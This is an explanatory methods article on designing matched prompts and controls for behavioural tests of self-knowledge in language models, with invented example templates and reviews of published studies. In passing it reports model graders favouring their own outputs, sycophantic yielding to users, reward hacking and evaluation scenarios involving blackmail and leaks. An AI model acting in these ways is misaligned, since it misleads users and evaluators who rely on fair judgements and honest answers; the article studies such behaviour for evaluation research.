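# Constructing matched prompt sets for behavioural tests of self-knowledge in language models

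## What the tests measure and why their prompts need matching

In research on large language models, self-knowledge means accurate information that a model has about itself and uses, such as which texts it wrote, which tasks it can do and which of its answers are right. A behavioural test of self-knowledge judges the model by the choices and answers it gives in response to prompts, without examining its internal computations. Such tests have practical uses. Developers often use one model to grade the output of others, and a grader that recognises its own work may give it a higher score. A model that acts on its own over many steps can waste money or do damage by starting tasks it cannot finish.

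The score on such a test depends heavily on how the experimenter built the prompts. When a model does well on one group of prompts and badly on another, the gap is evidence about self-knowledge only if the groups differ in nothing else that affects the answers. Matching the prompts means removing those other differences, or at least reducing them.

### Three kinds of self-knowledge

Self-recognition is a model's ability to distinguish its own text from text by another model or a person. An invented sample prompt is "Here are two summaries of the same article. Which one did you write? Answer A or B." Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, ran this kind of test on news summaries, using both pairs of texts with a choice between them and single texts with a yes/no question. They use "self" only to mean that the same underlying model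 wrote the text and judges it, and they don't claim that the model has any notion of itself. This meaning of "self" is sensible for the other two kinds as well.

Capability awareness is a model's ability to predict, before attempting a task, whether it will succeed. Another invented prompt shows how this might be tested: "Here is a programming task. Do not solve it yet. How likely is it, from 0 to 100%, that your code will pass the tests?" In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models a question like this about 1,140 Python tasks, and had them attempt the tasks in separate prompts. Many newer models write out hidden working before they reply. On a short task, that working can contain the whole solution, so the model would be reporting on a finished attempt instead of predicting. Barkan and colleagues therefore set the allowance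 for hidden working to zero for these tasks, which they list among the study's limitations.

A model shows metacognition when it monitors its own answers and knowledge, recognises which answers are right, and acts on that. An invented prompt to test this might read: "Which river flows through Lyon and Avignon? Give your answer, then your confidence that it is right, from 0 to 100%."

Other writers draw these lines differently. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) reviews the field, finds no agreed definition of metacognition, and adopts a broad one that includes predictions of success. *Know Thyself?* (Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) calls self-recognition a metacognitive capability, whereas *AI Awareness* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) places it under self-awareness, which it treats as related to but distinct from metacognition. A test's label is therefore a poor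 guide to its content, and what the prompt required the model to do is a better one.

### Choices scored against a record

A behavioural test of self-knowledge needs a fact about the model that the experimenter has recorded. For self-recognition, this is the log of which model produced which text. For capability awareness, it is the result of running the model's code against the tests. For metacognition, it is the model's answer, marked against an answer key. The score measures how well the model's choices agree with the record.

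A questionnaire has no such record. One example is the Metacognition Self-Assessment Scale, which was designed for people. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also gives it to models, alongside scored tasks. Respondents rate from 1 to 5 how well each statement applies to them. A model that gives itself a 5 may be right, or it may be reproducing the way people write about themselves, and the rating looks the same either way. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) argues that models' self-reports are almost inherently untrustworthy, because models have absorbed a great deal of human introspective writing and their training rewards plausible and pleasing responses.

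Ackerman's alternative borrows from experiments on animals. The model first takes an ordinary test, and the experimenter records which questions it got right. Later, in what Ackerman calls the Delegate Game, the model sees questions from that test and either answers each one or hands it to a teammate, aiming for the highest combined score. No one asks the model how sure it is. If it has usable information about its own knowledge, it should hand over the questions it got wrong earlier more often than the ones it got right.

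A behavioural test can still include numerical self-ratings. The probabilities that Barkan and colleagues collected are self-reports in form, but each can be checked against an outcome, unlike the answers to the questionnaire.

### Two meanings of "domain"

Papers on self-knowledge often say that a model's performance varies "by domain", but the word has two senses. It can mean the kind of self-knowledge, such as self-recognition or metacognition, or the subject domain, which is the topic or task type of the material, such as history, coding or summarisation. Liu and colleagues ask whether metacognition is consistent across subject domains, and they ask separately whether the answer depends on the metacognitive skill being tested. Other papers mix the two senses, and *AwarenessBench* uses both in adjacent sections.

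To compare history with chemistry, the researcher must change the material in the prompts but can keep the question to the model word for word the same. Comparing self-recognition with capability awareness requires a different question, though much of the material can stay. Either design could lead to a claim that self-knowledge is "domain-specific", but the possible errors differ between the two.

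### An invented gap of 20 points

The numbers in this example are invented. A researcher gives a model 200 self-recognition prompts, each showing one news summary by the model and one by a journalist, in random order, and asking which one the model wrote. The model picks correctly in 160 cases, or 80%. The researcher also gives it 200 programming tasks and asks of each, "Will you solve this? Answer yes or no." The model's predictions match the outcomes in 120 cases, or 60%. These scores alone don't show that the model recognises its own writing better than it predicts its own success.

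The item in each prompt is the content the model judges, here a pair of summaries or a programming task. The template is the fixed wording around the item, including the question and the answer options. The researcher's two groups of prompts differ in both item and template, and at least three of the differences could produce the gap.

If the model's summary is the longer one in 160 of the 200 pairs, the model can score 80% by always picking the longer summary as its own, without being able to tell who wrote either one.

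The answer format differs too. One template offers a choice between A and B, and the other asks for a yes or a no. Suppose the model has a strong tendency to answer "yes" to questions about its abilities. This is plausible, since every model that Barkan and colleagues tested overestimated its success rate. If it says "yes" to all 200 tasks and solves 120 of them, it scores 60% regardless of its self-knowledge. This bias can't arise in the A-or-B test because "yes" isn't an option.

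Difficulty also limits how accurately a model can predict its own success. Suppose its output varies a little between attempts, and it solves each of the 200 tasks on 60% of attempts. Even with perfect information about these odds, it could do no better than answer "yes" each time, which would be right about 60% of the time. In general, if the chance of success on an item is *p*, nobody predicting a single attempt in advance can expect to be right more often than the larger of *p* and 1 − *p*. Tests of authorship have no such limit, because who wrote the text is already settled by the time of the test.

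Each of these differences is a confound, meaning a feature that differs between the groups being compared and could itself produce the difference in scores. These confounds are enough to explain both numbers without any self-knowledge.

A matched set fixes this by using two or more groups of prompts that are alike in every feature that could affect the answer except the one under test. The researcher could draw both tests from one pool of programming tasks, 100 that the model nearly always solves and 100 that it nearly always fails. One group of prompts contains the task and the question "Will you solve this? Answer yes or no." The other contains the task, a finished solution and the question "Did you write this? Answer yes or no." Half of the solutions come from the model and half from another model, and the researcher picks them so that the halves are alike in length and in how often the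 code works. Saying "yes" every time now scores 50% on both tests, and the length of a solution no longer helps the model guess who wrote it. If the 20-point gap remains, the three explanations above don't account for it, but if it shrinks to two points, the original finding was mostly a product of the prompts.

But because the repaired set contains only very easy and very hard tasks, a model could predict its success from how hard each task would be for anyone. Repairs of this kind often introduce another confound, so the matching needs checking afterwards.

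### What has to match

The wording and answer format have to match because a model may favour one answer, or one position on the page, regardless of the item. The texts shown have to match in length, style and quality, or the model can identify its own text by a simple rule. Difficulty has to match for the particular model under test, since one model may always solve a task that another solves only half the time. The base rate, which is the share of items for which a given answer such as "yes" is correct, also has to match.

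Published results show how large these effects can be. In 2024 Panickssery and colleagues showed each pair of summaries twice, with the order swapped. GPT-4 reversed its choice in 25% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 58% and Llama 2 in 89%. These are old models and the rates are history, but for Llama 2 the position of a summary mattered far more than anything in it. (The team averaged the model's confidence over both orders to correct for this.)

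Bai and colleagues asked ten models to identify which of them had written each of 1,000 texts of about 500 words. The models gave 97.7% of their attributions to the GPT and Claude families, which had written 40% of the texts, and their reasoning often linked good writing with those families. A model from either family could look self-aware on such a test just by attributing well-written texts to its own family. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that published self-recognition results disagree with one another. How far this bias explains those results depends on the texts in each study.

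The base rate is the easiest of the four to overlook. Bai and colleagues also ran a yes/no version, in which each model had written only a tenth of the texts, so answering "no" every time scores 90%. The models did worse than that, averaging 82.1% on texts of about 100 words and 72.3% on longer ones. GPT-4's 73.5% accuracy in the pairs test in 2024 is a stronger result than the 82.1%, because guessing in that test gets only 50%. Barkan and colleagues avoided this problem in one of their experiments, where the model accepts or declines programming contracts, gaining a dollar for each success and losing one for each failure. They chose contracts that the model had a 50% chance of completing, so accepting every contract earns nothing on average, the same as declining every one.

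### From calibration to many separate tests

This line of work goes back at least to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), which studied calibration, or how closely a model's stated confidence matches its rate of correct answers. It used two measures. P(True) is the probability a model assigns to a particular proposed answer being correct. P(IK), for "I know", is the probability it assigns to answering a question correctly without being shown a proposed answer. In the terms above, P(True) belongs to metacognition and P(IK) to capability awareness. This early study also found that question format affected the results. The larger models of the time were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format, but replacing one of the options with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration significantly worse.

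In a footnote to the same paper, Kadavath and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained to predict P(IK) might learn how hard a question is in general rather than whether it knows the answer itself. They addressed this confound only in part, by comparing two models of roughly equal ability but different training data. Each model predicted its own successes somewhat better than the other's.

In 2024 Laine and colleagues published the Situational Awareness Dataset, a broad benchmark of what models know about themselves and their circumstances. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) reports that the dataset's self-recognition tasks, which used continuations of texts, were harder than earlier tasks that used summaries. It also reports that success depended on the prompt as well as the model.

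The number of separate tests grew in 2025 and 2026. In *The Self-Execution Benchmark*, Ezra, Weizman and Azaria (2025) had models predict features of their own responses, such as whether they would refuse a question, and found that the models generally did poorly. Bai's team, Ackerman, and Barkan's team published experiments the same year, each with its own items, templates and scoring. Their main results are on different scales. Bai's team reports accuracy, on a test where always answering "no" would score 90%. Ackerman reports the correlation between a model's earlier correctness and its decision to answer or delegate, controlling for visible signs of difficulty, and the highest value for any model was 0.3. Barkan's team reports how often a model gives a higher probability to a task it can solve than to one it cannot, where guessing gives 0.5. In their 2026 review, Liu and colleagues conclude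 that inconsistent prompts, subject domains and ways of eliciting confidence make it hard to compare such findings reliably.

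## Choosing the comparison and its control condition

Matching two self-knowledge tests to each other, as in the repaired programming example, does not show whether either score reflects self-knowledge. To test this, a researcher needs a control condition, which is a prompt that makes the same demands as the test prompt except that it does not require self-knowledge. If the model does as well on the control as on the test, the test score is not evidence that it has self-knowledge. The choice of control determines which other explanations the researcher can rule out.

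### Four comparisons, from tight to loose

Suppose the item is a programming task with a finished solution, and the test question is "Did you write this solution?" The controls in this table are invented.

| What changes | Example of a control | What stays fixed | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question | "Does this solution use recursion?" | The item and the model answering | How hard the question is, and how often "yes" is correct |
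| The agent asked about | "Did GPT-5.5 write this solution?" | The item, the model answering and nearly all the wording | The correct answers, and any habit of describing oneself more favourably than others |
| The model answering | The original prompt, put to a second model and scored against the first model's record | Every word of the prompt, and the correct answers | The second model's ability, training and biases |
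| The items | "Did you write this essay?" | The question and the model answering | Length, style, difficulty, base rate and anything else about the items |

The order from tightest to loosest is only a rule of thumb. A new model gets the same prompt but is an entirely different system, so a badly chosen one is a worse control than a well-chosen other agent. Changing the question keeps the item intact, as when authorship and quality questions are paired on the same texts. Changing the items is the loosest comparison, but comparing history with chemistry requires it. The remedy is to run one of the tighter controls within each subject domain.

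A still tighter comparison keeps the prompt identical. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers add a pattern representing a concept such as "bread" to a model's internal activity, then ask the model whether it detects an injected thought. The control is the same prompt with nothing injected. The base version of Gemma 3 27B, which has only learned to continue text, claimed to detect something in about 40% of the trials with an injection and 42.3% of the control trials, so its claims are not evidence that it detected the injections. The chat version claimed detection in only 10.8% of injected trials but in none of the controls, which is much better evidence despite the lower rate. Most behavioural tests can't use this method because it requires intervening inside the model.

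### Self against teammate

*Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) uses a text game to compare how well a model understands its own knowledge and a teammate's. The model plays with teammate B against C and D. It reads a short story in which the players put objects into a bag, a box or a basket, move them about, and walk in and out of the room. Players outside the room can't see what happens inside. At the end, the model learns which player will have to name the contents of one container for a point. Before that player answers, the model can ask a player what is in the container, tell a player what is in it, or pass. It loses half a point for asking or telling and nothing for passing.

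In the self-knowledge task, the model itself must name the contents. If it saw the object go in and stayed in the room, it should pass. If it left while others stayed behind, the contents may have changed and it should ask B. In the teammate-knowledge task, B must name the contents and the model knows what they are. The model should pass if B knows too, and should tell B if someone switched the object after B left. A model that takes the same action every time scores 50% on either task.

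Ackerman tested 28 models released since May 2024. When the models had to act without writing out any reasoning, none scored notably above 50% on self-knowledge, though the most recent ones matched human players on the teammate task. With reasoning, several recent models also reached the human level on self-knowledge, and the best were nearly perfect on every task.

Two control runs were meant to show why models failed without reasoning. One replaced the story with a list of who knew what. The other kept the story but replaced the choice of action with a question that had a one-word answer, such as whether the model, or B, knew for certain what the container held. The scores are averages for the more capable models, and the last row includes slightly fewer models.

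| Version of the game, without reasoning | Self-knowledge | Teammate knowledge | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 53.2% | 89.3% | 36.1 |
| List of who knows what | 91.9% | 98.1% | 6.2 |
| One-word question | 61.5% | 95.0% | 33.5 |

The list shows that these models understood the rules and could pick the right action once they had the facts about each player. On the one-word question, they misjudged their own knowledge even though they only had to say yes or no, so the trouble wasn't in turning knowledge into action. The gap also depends on which models are in the sample. Among the seven weakest models available, the one-word scores were 73.8% and 86.4%, a gap of less than 13 points.

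The two tasks differ in more than the agent, which complicates Ackerman's conclusion that the models are specifically impaired at representing the idea that things may have changed without their knowledge. When B is out of date, the story describes the change, with C moving the ball while B is away. When the model is out of date, the story stops, because the model can't read about events it is supposed to have missed. It has to infer from the rules that something may have happened. In one of the published failures, DeepSeek-R1 reasoned that nothing had changed after it left because the story described no change, and it passed. The list version supplies the missing step, because the model's own entry includes the sentence "Things can happen while you are out of the room." A jump of almost 39 points would be expected if the difficulty were in reasoning about events that the story leaves out,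 regardless of who missed them.

A closer control would put B in the model's position. B leaves, then the model leaves, C stays inside, and the model is asked whether B knows for certain what the bag contains. The correct answer is no, for the same unstated reason. If models failed here too, their weakness would be in reasoning about unseen events rather than about themselves. Ackerman's teammate scenarios don't cover this case, because the model stays in the room in all of them.

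The pronouns also differ: the model reads "You leave the room" in one case and "B leaves the room" in the other. One of Ackerman's results suggests that this may matter. When models reasoned about the self-knowledge task, those that called themselves "you" tended to do worse, and those that wrote "I" tended to do better, up to a point. Very heavy use of "I" occurred in traces where the model kept insisting that it knew. This is only a correlation, and it concerns the models' wording rather than the prompt's. A model may write "I" because it has already understood its position in the game. To test the effect of the pronoun itself, the story could call the model "A", its existing name in the game. Until someone runs these versions, the gap is good evidence that one task is harder than the other, but weaker evidence of a deficit specific to the self.

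### Self against AI models in general

The other agent does not have to be a specific one. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models how they would behave, then asked the same about "capable AI agents in general". They also measured how each model behaved on nine evaluations. In the sycophancy evaluation, a model answers exam questions in many subjects, a user disputes its correct answers, and the researchers record how often it gives way in each subject. The score is the correlation, *r*, between these rates and the model's predictions of them, so a model can score well by knowing which subjects it gives way in most, even if its overall estimate is too low.

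When the models saw only a description of the situation, their predictions barely tracked their behaviour, with an average *r* of 0.04. Showing them the exact questions raised this to 0.24, but the same material with the generic agent as the subject gave 0.28, a difference well within the margin of error. Without that comparison, the 0.24 would look like a modest amount of self-knowledge.

A further check, which needs no new prompts, is to score a model's predictions about itself against the behaviour of every other model. The predictions should fit that model's own behaviour best if they rest on self-knowledge, and fit all the models about equally well if they rest on a general picture of how AI assistants behave. Blandfort and Pawar found a correlation of 0.27 with the model's own behaviour and 0.25 with that of others, so almost none of what the predictions captured was specific to the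 model. They also averaged the other models' predictions about themselves, and this average predicted a model's behaviour better than the model's own predictions did (0.35 against 0.24). Some of that advantage is to be expected, because an average of many predictions is less noisy than a single one. The comparison of 0.27 with 0.25 doesn't have this problem.

A low correlation can also mean that there was little to predict. The measured rates come from small samples, and a model that gives way on three questions out of 20 today might give way on five tomorrow. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated a noise ceiling for each model on each evaluation, the highest correlation a perfect predictor could reach. They used the recorded rates and sample sizes to simulate pairs of repeat measurements, took the correlation between the paired measurements as the reliability, and used its square root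 as the ceiling. A reliability of 0.64, for example, gives a ceiling of 0.8.

They excluded 15 of the 108 combinations of model and evaluation, either because reliability was below 0.5 or because the behaviour never varied. GPT-5.5, for instance, took the harmful action in none of 24 versions of some scenarios about blackmail, leaks and letting a person die, so there were no differences to predict. The rule uses only measured behaviour, so it can't favour either the self question or the generic one.

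Even when a model's behaviour is reliable, a test can't separate self-knowledge from knowledge of models in general if all the models behave alike. If *r*<sub>pool</sub> is the correlation between a model's rates and the average of the other models' rates, and *c* is the noise ceiling, then 1 − (*r*<sub>pool</sub>/*c*)² estimates the share of the reliable variation that is specific to the model. This share was about 4% for accuracy on exam questions, where models mostly find the same subjects hard, and as much as 97% for some tests of acting within a policy. Failing to beat a generic answer is therefore weak evidence against self-knowledge on the exam questions, and much stronger evidence on those policy tests.

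Blandfort and Pawar also ran the kind of pronoun check that Ackerman's game lacks, rewriting the descriptions so that "you" could appear only in the final question. On these versions, changing the subject from the model to a generic agent made no real difference to the correlation (0.07 against 0.06). When "you" appeared throughout the description, the generic question had produced the higher correlation (0.19 against 0.11). The change of subject did affect the level of the answers. Where a high rate would be harmful, models working from a description put their own rate 15 points below that of the generic agent. A researcher who compared average answers instead of correlations could easily mistake this favourable bias for self-knowledge.

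Some self-reports predict behaviour. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) gave models questionnaires about their intentions in a specific task, then gave them the task. On three of four tasks, the average correlation was 0.40 when both took place in one conversation. Across separate conversations, the correlation persisted for honesty and implicit bias but collapsed for sycophancy. In a shared conversation, the model's earlier answers are in its context and it may simply stay consistent with them, so the self-report and the behaviour should come from separate conversations. The correlations were also measured across different settings of the same model, so they show whether its reports and behaviour vary together, but not whether its reports match its own behaviour better than that of other models.

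### A second model as the control

Giving the prompt to a second model tests whether an outsider could have produced the same answer. An untrained outsider is easy to beat, since it may know nothing about how the first model behaves. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, dealt with this by training it. They fine-tuned one model, M1, to predict features of its own responses to hypothetical prompts, such as whether the number it would give is even, or what the second character of its reply would be. They then fine-tuned another model, M2, to predict M1, using the same number and mix of examples. Finally, both models predicted M1's behaviour on datasets held out from the training. (The team asked for a feature of the response because a model could get the full response right by ignoring the question around the prompt and just answering the prompt.)

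With Llama 3.1 70B as M1 and GPT-4o as M2, M1 predicted its own behaviour more accurately than M2 did, by 17 percentage points, even though GPT-4o was generally the stronger model. Binder and colleagues then changed M1's behaviour through further fine-tuning that included no facts about the new behaviour, and M1's predictions changed to match. They took the results as evidence that M1 has privileged access to itself, which an outside observer lacks. The models succeeded only on simple tasks. They struggled to predict features of long outputs such as stories, and before they were trained to predict their own behaviour, they did no better than always giving the most common answer.

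In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) argue that a correct self-report doesn't count as introspection without privileged access. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake up. The person can now say correctly whether they have a fever, but so could anyone else who reads the thermometer. Song and colleagues count a process as introspection only if it gives information about a model's internal states more reliably than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) bases a strict criterion of its own on their work.

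Song and colleagues challenged Comşa and Shanahan's claim that a model introspects when it writes a sentence and then correctly judges from it whether its temperature (the setting that controls how random its word choices are) was high or low. They asked four models for factual, neutral or "crazy" sentences. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. They were also no better at judging their own temperature than other models were, given the same prompt and sentence. This comparison with other models adds less than it seems to, because all the judgements were no better than chance, and a model with access to its setting would have beaten chance.

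The objection has much less force against the experiment by Binder and colleagues. M2 is the kind of third party it calls for, trained on M1's behaviour and more capable in general, and it still did worse than M1. Song and colleagues accept this in their conclusion, citing the experiment as evidence of privileged self-access in larger models with fine-tuning. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) also credits the original injection experiment with demonstrating privileged access. A strict reader could still reply that anyone able to run M1 can give it the hypothetical prompt and read the answer, using about the same amount of computation. Whether that counts as a process "open to a third party" depends on the definition, so changing M2 would not settle it.

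Similarity between the two models can also confound the comparison. A model might answer every question about another agent from its own leanings. It would then be right more often about similar models than dissimilar ones, and most often about itself, without knowing which leanings are peculiar to it. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Hu and Mahowald, 2025) therefore controls for the similarity between two models' internal predictions. It also points out that Binder and colleagues needed fine-tuning to get strong signs of introspection.

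There is some sign of this in Blandfort and Pawar's data. When models saw exam questions and predicted how another model, identified by name, would do, their predictions fitted their own accuracy (0.28) better than the named model's (0.21). This result comes from development data, though, and related patterns in that data didn't hold up in the final test. A researcher can check for this effect by using several second models that differ in how closely they resemble M1, and seeing whether M1 still does better than its similarity to itself would predict.

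Blandfort and Pawar also repeated this kind of training on four models. Llama 3.3 70B went from 45.8% to 73.6% at predicting features of its replies to single prompts, but its descriptions of how it behaves across situations hardly improved (the correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.19). An advantage over M2 is therefore evidence that a model can predict its reply to a specific prompt, but not that it knows its own tendencies in general.

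### The difference of differences

A control shows how far a model's self-knowledge score exceeds what the same demands produce without self-knowledge. To compare two domains, A and B, the researcher works out this advantage in each and subtracts one from the other:

difference of differences = (self<sub>A</sub> − control<sub>A</sub>) − (self<sub>B</sub> − control<sub>B</sub>)

In a hypothetical test, a model predicts whether it will answer each of 200 history questions and 200 chemistry questions correctly. As a control, a second model, trained on the first model's past results, predicts which of the same questions the first model will answer correctly.

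| | Self | Control | Self minus control |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 78% | 70% | 8 points |
| Chemistry | 64% | 58% | 6 points |

The self score is 14 points higher in history, but the control score is also 12 points higher, so self-knowledge isn't needed to explain those 12 points. The difference of differences is only 8 − 6 = 2 points. Perhaps the difficult history questions are easier to recognise from their wording. Building a predictor from the question text could test this.

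The method assumes that the control absorbs the same nuisance in both domains. Let *K* be what self-knowledge adds to the self score, *N* everything else that goes into it, and *M* the control score. Then

difference of differences = (*K*<sub>A</sub> − *K*<sub>B</sub>) + [(*N*<sub>A</sub> − *M*<sub>A</sub>) − (*N*<sub>B</sub> − *M*<sub>B</sub>)]

The difference of differences equals the first bracket, which the researcher wants to measure, only if the second bracket is zero. The control can miss some nuisance effects, as long as what it misses is the same size in A and B. If the second model is poor at chemistry and scores 52% there instead of 58%, the advantage in chemistry rises to 12 points and the difference of differences falls to −4. Chemistry then appears to be the domain with better self-knowledge, even though the first model hasn't changed.

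Published data give reason to doubt this assumption. Blandfort and Pawar found that changing the subject from a generic agent to the model itself lowered the predicted rate of reward hacking (here, picking an answer that earns more points but that the model believes is wrong) by 32 points and raised predicted exam accuracy by 7 points. If a score depends on the level of the answers, a generic-agent control would leave nuisance effects of very different sizes in the scores for those two domains. The assumption is even harder to defend when A and B are kinds of self-knowledge, such as self-recognition and capability awareness, because the control question must then change with the test question.

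Subtraction also combines the random errors of four scores. If the errors in the history and chemistry example were independent, the standard error of the 2-point result would be about 6.5 points, and the 95% interval would run from roughly −11 to +15. Because both models make predictions about the same questions, pairing those predictions by question will usually narrow the interval. Even so, 200 questions per domain is too few to detect a 2-point difference.

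## Matching wording and answer format

A sentence that appears in the test prompt but not in the control can change the difference between their scores. Even careful published prompts contain mismatches in wording, though these should be the easiest differences to remove because the researcher writes the whole template.

The method comes from linguistics. A minimal pair is two expressions that differ in a single element, such as "The keys are here" and "The keys is here". If a speaker accepts one and rejects the other, the verb must be the reason. Researchers in natural language processing extended the idea to contrast sets. They make small changes to a test item that change its right answer, then check whether a model's answer changes too. Matched templates instead keep the item the same and change the question.

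### Writing the skeleton

The researcher first writes a skeleton, which is the text that all conditions share, with a gap for the words that carry the construct (the ability under test). For a summary, the skeleton could contain the article, the summary, the gap, and then "Reply 1 for yes or 2 for no. Give only the number." The test version fills the gap with "Did you write this summary?" and the control with "Is this summary fully accurate?" The researcher then checks the finished prompts for other differences:

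1. Length. It is better to cut the longer version than to pad the shorter one, because padding can carry meaning too.
2. Grammatical person. If the test question contains "you", the control can contain a harmless one, as in "Do you think this summary is accurate?"
3. Negation. "Would you get this wrong?" reverses what "yes" means, so it isn't a paraphrase of "Would you get this right?" *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025), which asks models to compare two things, checks paraphrases separately from the switch between asking for the larger and asking for the smaller.
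4. Base rates. If one prompt says that half the items are a "yes", the other must say so too, and it must be true of both.
5. Answer options. The number of options and their labels should match, and so should the way the prompt words the negative option. "No" and "another model wrote it" are different things to agree to.
6. Position of the question. Most language models process text from left to right, so a question placed before the item can influence how the model processes the item, and a question placed after it can't.

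The last step is to produce versions with the order of the options and the meaning of the labels swapped.

### One item under three templates

This invented example uses the question "Which planet in the solar system has the shortest day?" and the correct answer, "Jupiter". The researcher wants to compare capability awareness, metacognition and self-recognition, and starts from the three questions in the first row.

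| | Capability awareness | Metacognition | Self-recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | Would you answer this correctly? | Is this answer correct? | Did you write this answer? |
| Matched version | Do you think you would answer this correctly? | Do you think the answer above is correct? | Do you think you wrote the answer above? |
| Question about planets | Shown | Shown | Shown |
| "Jupiter" | Left out, or shown in a second version | Shown | Shown |
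| Base rate | "Yes" is correct for half the items | The same sentence | The same sentence |
| Reply | 1 for yes, 2 for no | The same | The same |

The matched questions all have eight words, open with "Do you think" and come after the item. The base-rate sentence can be identical too, but only if the researcher chooses items that make it true for all three questions. One way is to take 200 questions, 100 that the model reliably gets right and 100 that it reliably gets wrong, and show the model's own answer for half the questions in each group and another model's answer for the rest.

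| | Model's own answer shown | Other model's answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| 100 questions the model gets right | 50 correct | 25 correct, 25 wrong |
| 100 questions the model gets wrong | 50 wrong | 25 correct, 25 wrong |

"Yes" is now the correct reply for 100 of the 200 items under every template. Half of each author's answers are correct, so correctness does not indicate who wrote an answer.

Two mismatches remain that rewording cannot remove. The first is whether the prompt includes an answer. Questions about correctness and authorship need one, but a question that asks the model to predict whether it will answer correctly should not include one. Showing "Jupiter" in all three prompts would make them look alike but would undermine the capability test. On the 100 items with the model's own answer, that answer is correct exactly when the model can answer correctly. A model that judged the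 displayed answer perfectly, instead of predicting its own performance, would score 100 out of 100 on those items and 50 out of 100 on the others, or 75% overall. The main capability prompt should therefore leave the answer out. A second version that includes it can be used to estimate how much showing an answer changes the replies.

The second is who the model takes the author to be. The self-recognition prompt can't state who wrote the answer. A strict test of metacognition would state that the answer is the model's own and use only the 100 items where that is true. Half of those answers are correct, so the base rate would stay the same. But the two prompts would then differ in whether they state who wrote the answer.

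That assertion can change the result considerably. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) asked six open-weight models how confident they were that a given answer to a multiple-choice question was right. The same answer appeared either in the model's earlier message or in the user's message. On a scale from 0 to 1, average confidence was 0.158, 0.181 or 0.268 higher when the answer appeared in the model's message, depending on the confidence measure. A researcher who put the answer in the model's message under one template and in the user's message under another could get a gap of that size from placement alone. The safest comparison with self-recognition leaves the author unstated and puts the answer in the user's message under both templates. A separate run that attributes the answer to the model then shows the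 effect of attribution.

### A close reading of one published set

St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, compared models' judgements of authorship with their judgements of quality to see whether models claim whichever text looks better. They published all six templates in full, so readers can check the match line by line. They describe the two kinds of prompt as "nearly identical", which is fair for the prompts about pairs of texts but less so for those about single texts.

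For pairs, the authorship and quality prompts both introduce a user request and two responses, then show them in the same layout. Both end with an instruction to answer 1 for the first response or 2 for the second and to add nothing else. The authorship question is "Which response is your original output?" and the quality question is "Which one of the two responses would you rate as higher quality?" The only other difference is a 24-word sentence in the authorship prompt stating that one response is the model's own, from another conversation, and that a different language model generated the other.

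The sentence telling the model that one of the responses is its own could lead it to look for that response and rate it more highly. Adding the sentence to the quality prompt would match the wording, but it could also introduce this bias into the quality control. A researcher can run both questions with and without the sentence to see whether it changes the quality answers.

The single-text prompts differ more:

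| | Authorship | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Where the text came from | A random draw from a set, half by the model and half by a different one | Not mentioned |
| Question | "Is this response your original output?" | "Does this response meet your own standards of quality?" |
| Rejecting means | A different language model generated it | It does not meet the standards |

Telling the model that half the texts are its own gives it a target for how often to answer "yes", and implies that rejecting nearly all of them would be wrong about half the time. Bai and colleagues gave no such figure in their yes/no test. They report that GPT-5, when uncertain, leaned towards "no", reasoning that it was a bad idea to claim authorship without certainty. They also tried listing the ten candidate models in the prompt, which changed little. However, the list didn't include the share of texts from each model,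 so this result doesn't show what effect stating "half" would have.

The quality prompt states no base rate, so a model that finds most texts acceptable can say "yes" to nearly all of them. St. Amand and colleagues score the single-text quality test by averaging the rate at which the model accepts its own texts and the rate at which it rejects other models' texts. Suppose a model accepts 95% of its own texts and 90% of the others. Its score is (95 + 10)/2 = 52.5%. If a stated base rate had led it to accept half of all the texts, a model with the same ability to tell the two groups apart would have accepted about 57% of its own texts and 43% of the others, for a score of 57% (assuming that its quality judgements follow normal distributions with equal spread). The lower score would result from the model's threshold for saying "yes", but it would look like a weaker link between quality and authorship.

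The phrase "your own standards" causes a different problem because it asks for a comparison with a standard that the prompt doesn't specify, whereas the pairs prompt asks for a comparison between two texts. A strict model might reject everything. The words "your own" also refer to the model itself in a question meant to avoid authorship, and a model could take them to be asking whether it would have written the text.

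Judgements of authorship and quality agreed less closely for single texts than for pairs. St. Amand and colleagues point out that the single-text format pushes both scores towards 50%, which weakens any correlation. The mismatched wording is another possible reason for the weaker agreement. A better-matched quality prompt would keep the sentence about where the text came from, add that half of the texts are above median quality, and ask "Is this response in the better half?" The authorship prompt would include the same two sentences and ask "Is this response in your half?"

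The team also varied whether the texts appeared in a user's message or as the model's own earlier replies. The wording had to differ between the two because placing someone else's text among the model's replies requires an explanation of how it got there. In the single-text prompt, the team explained that the reply may have been replaced, gave the 50% figure as well as the word "half", and instructed the model to examine the response carefully. Only the explanation was unavoidable, since the instruction to be careful could have gone into both prompts or neither.

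### Swapping positions and labels

If a model favours the digit 1, the first option or the first text, swapping makes that bias help and hurt equally. The bias remains, but its effect on the average cancels.

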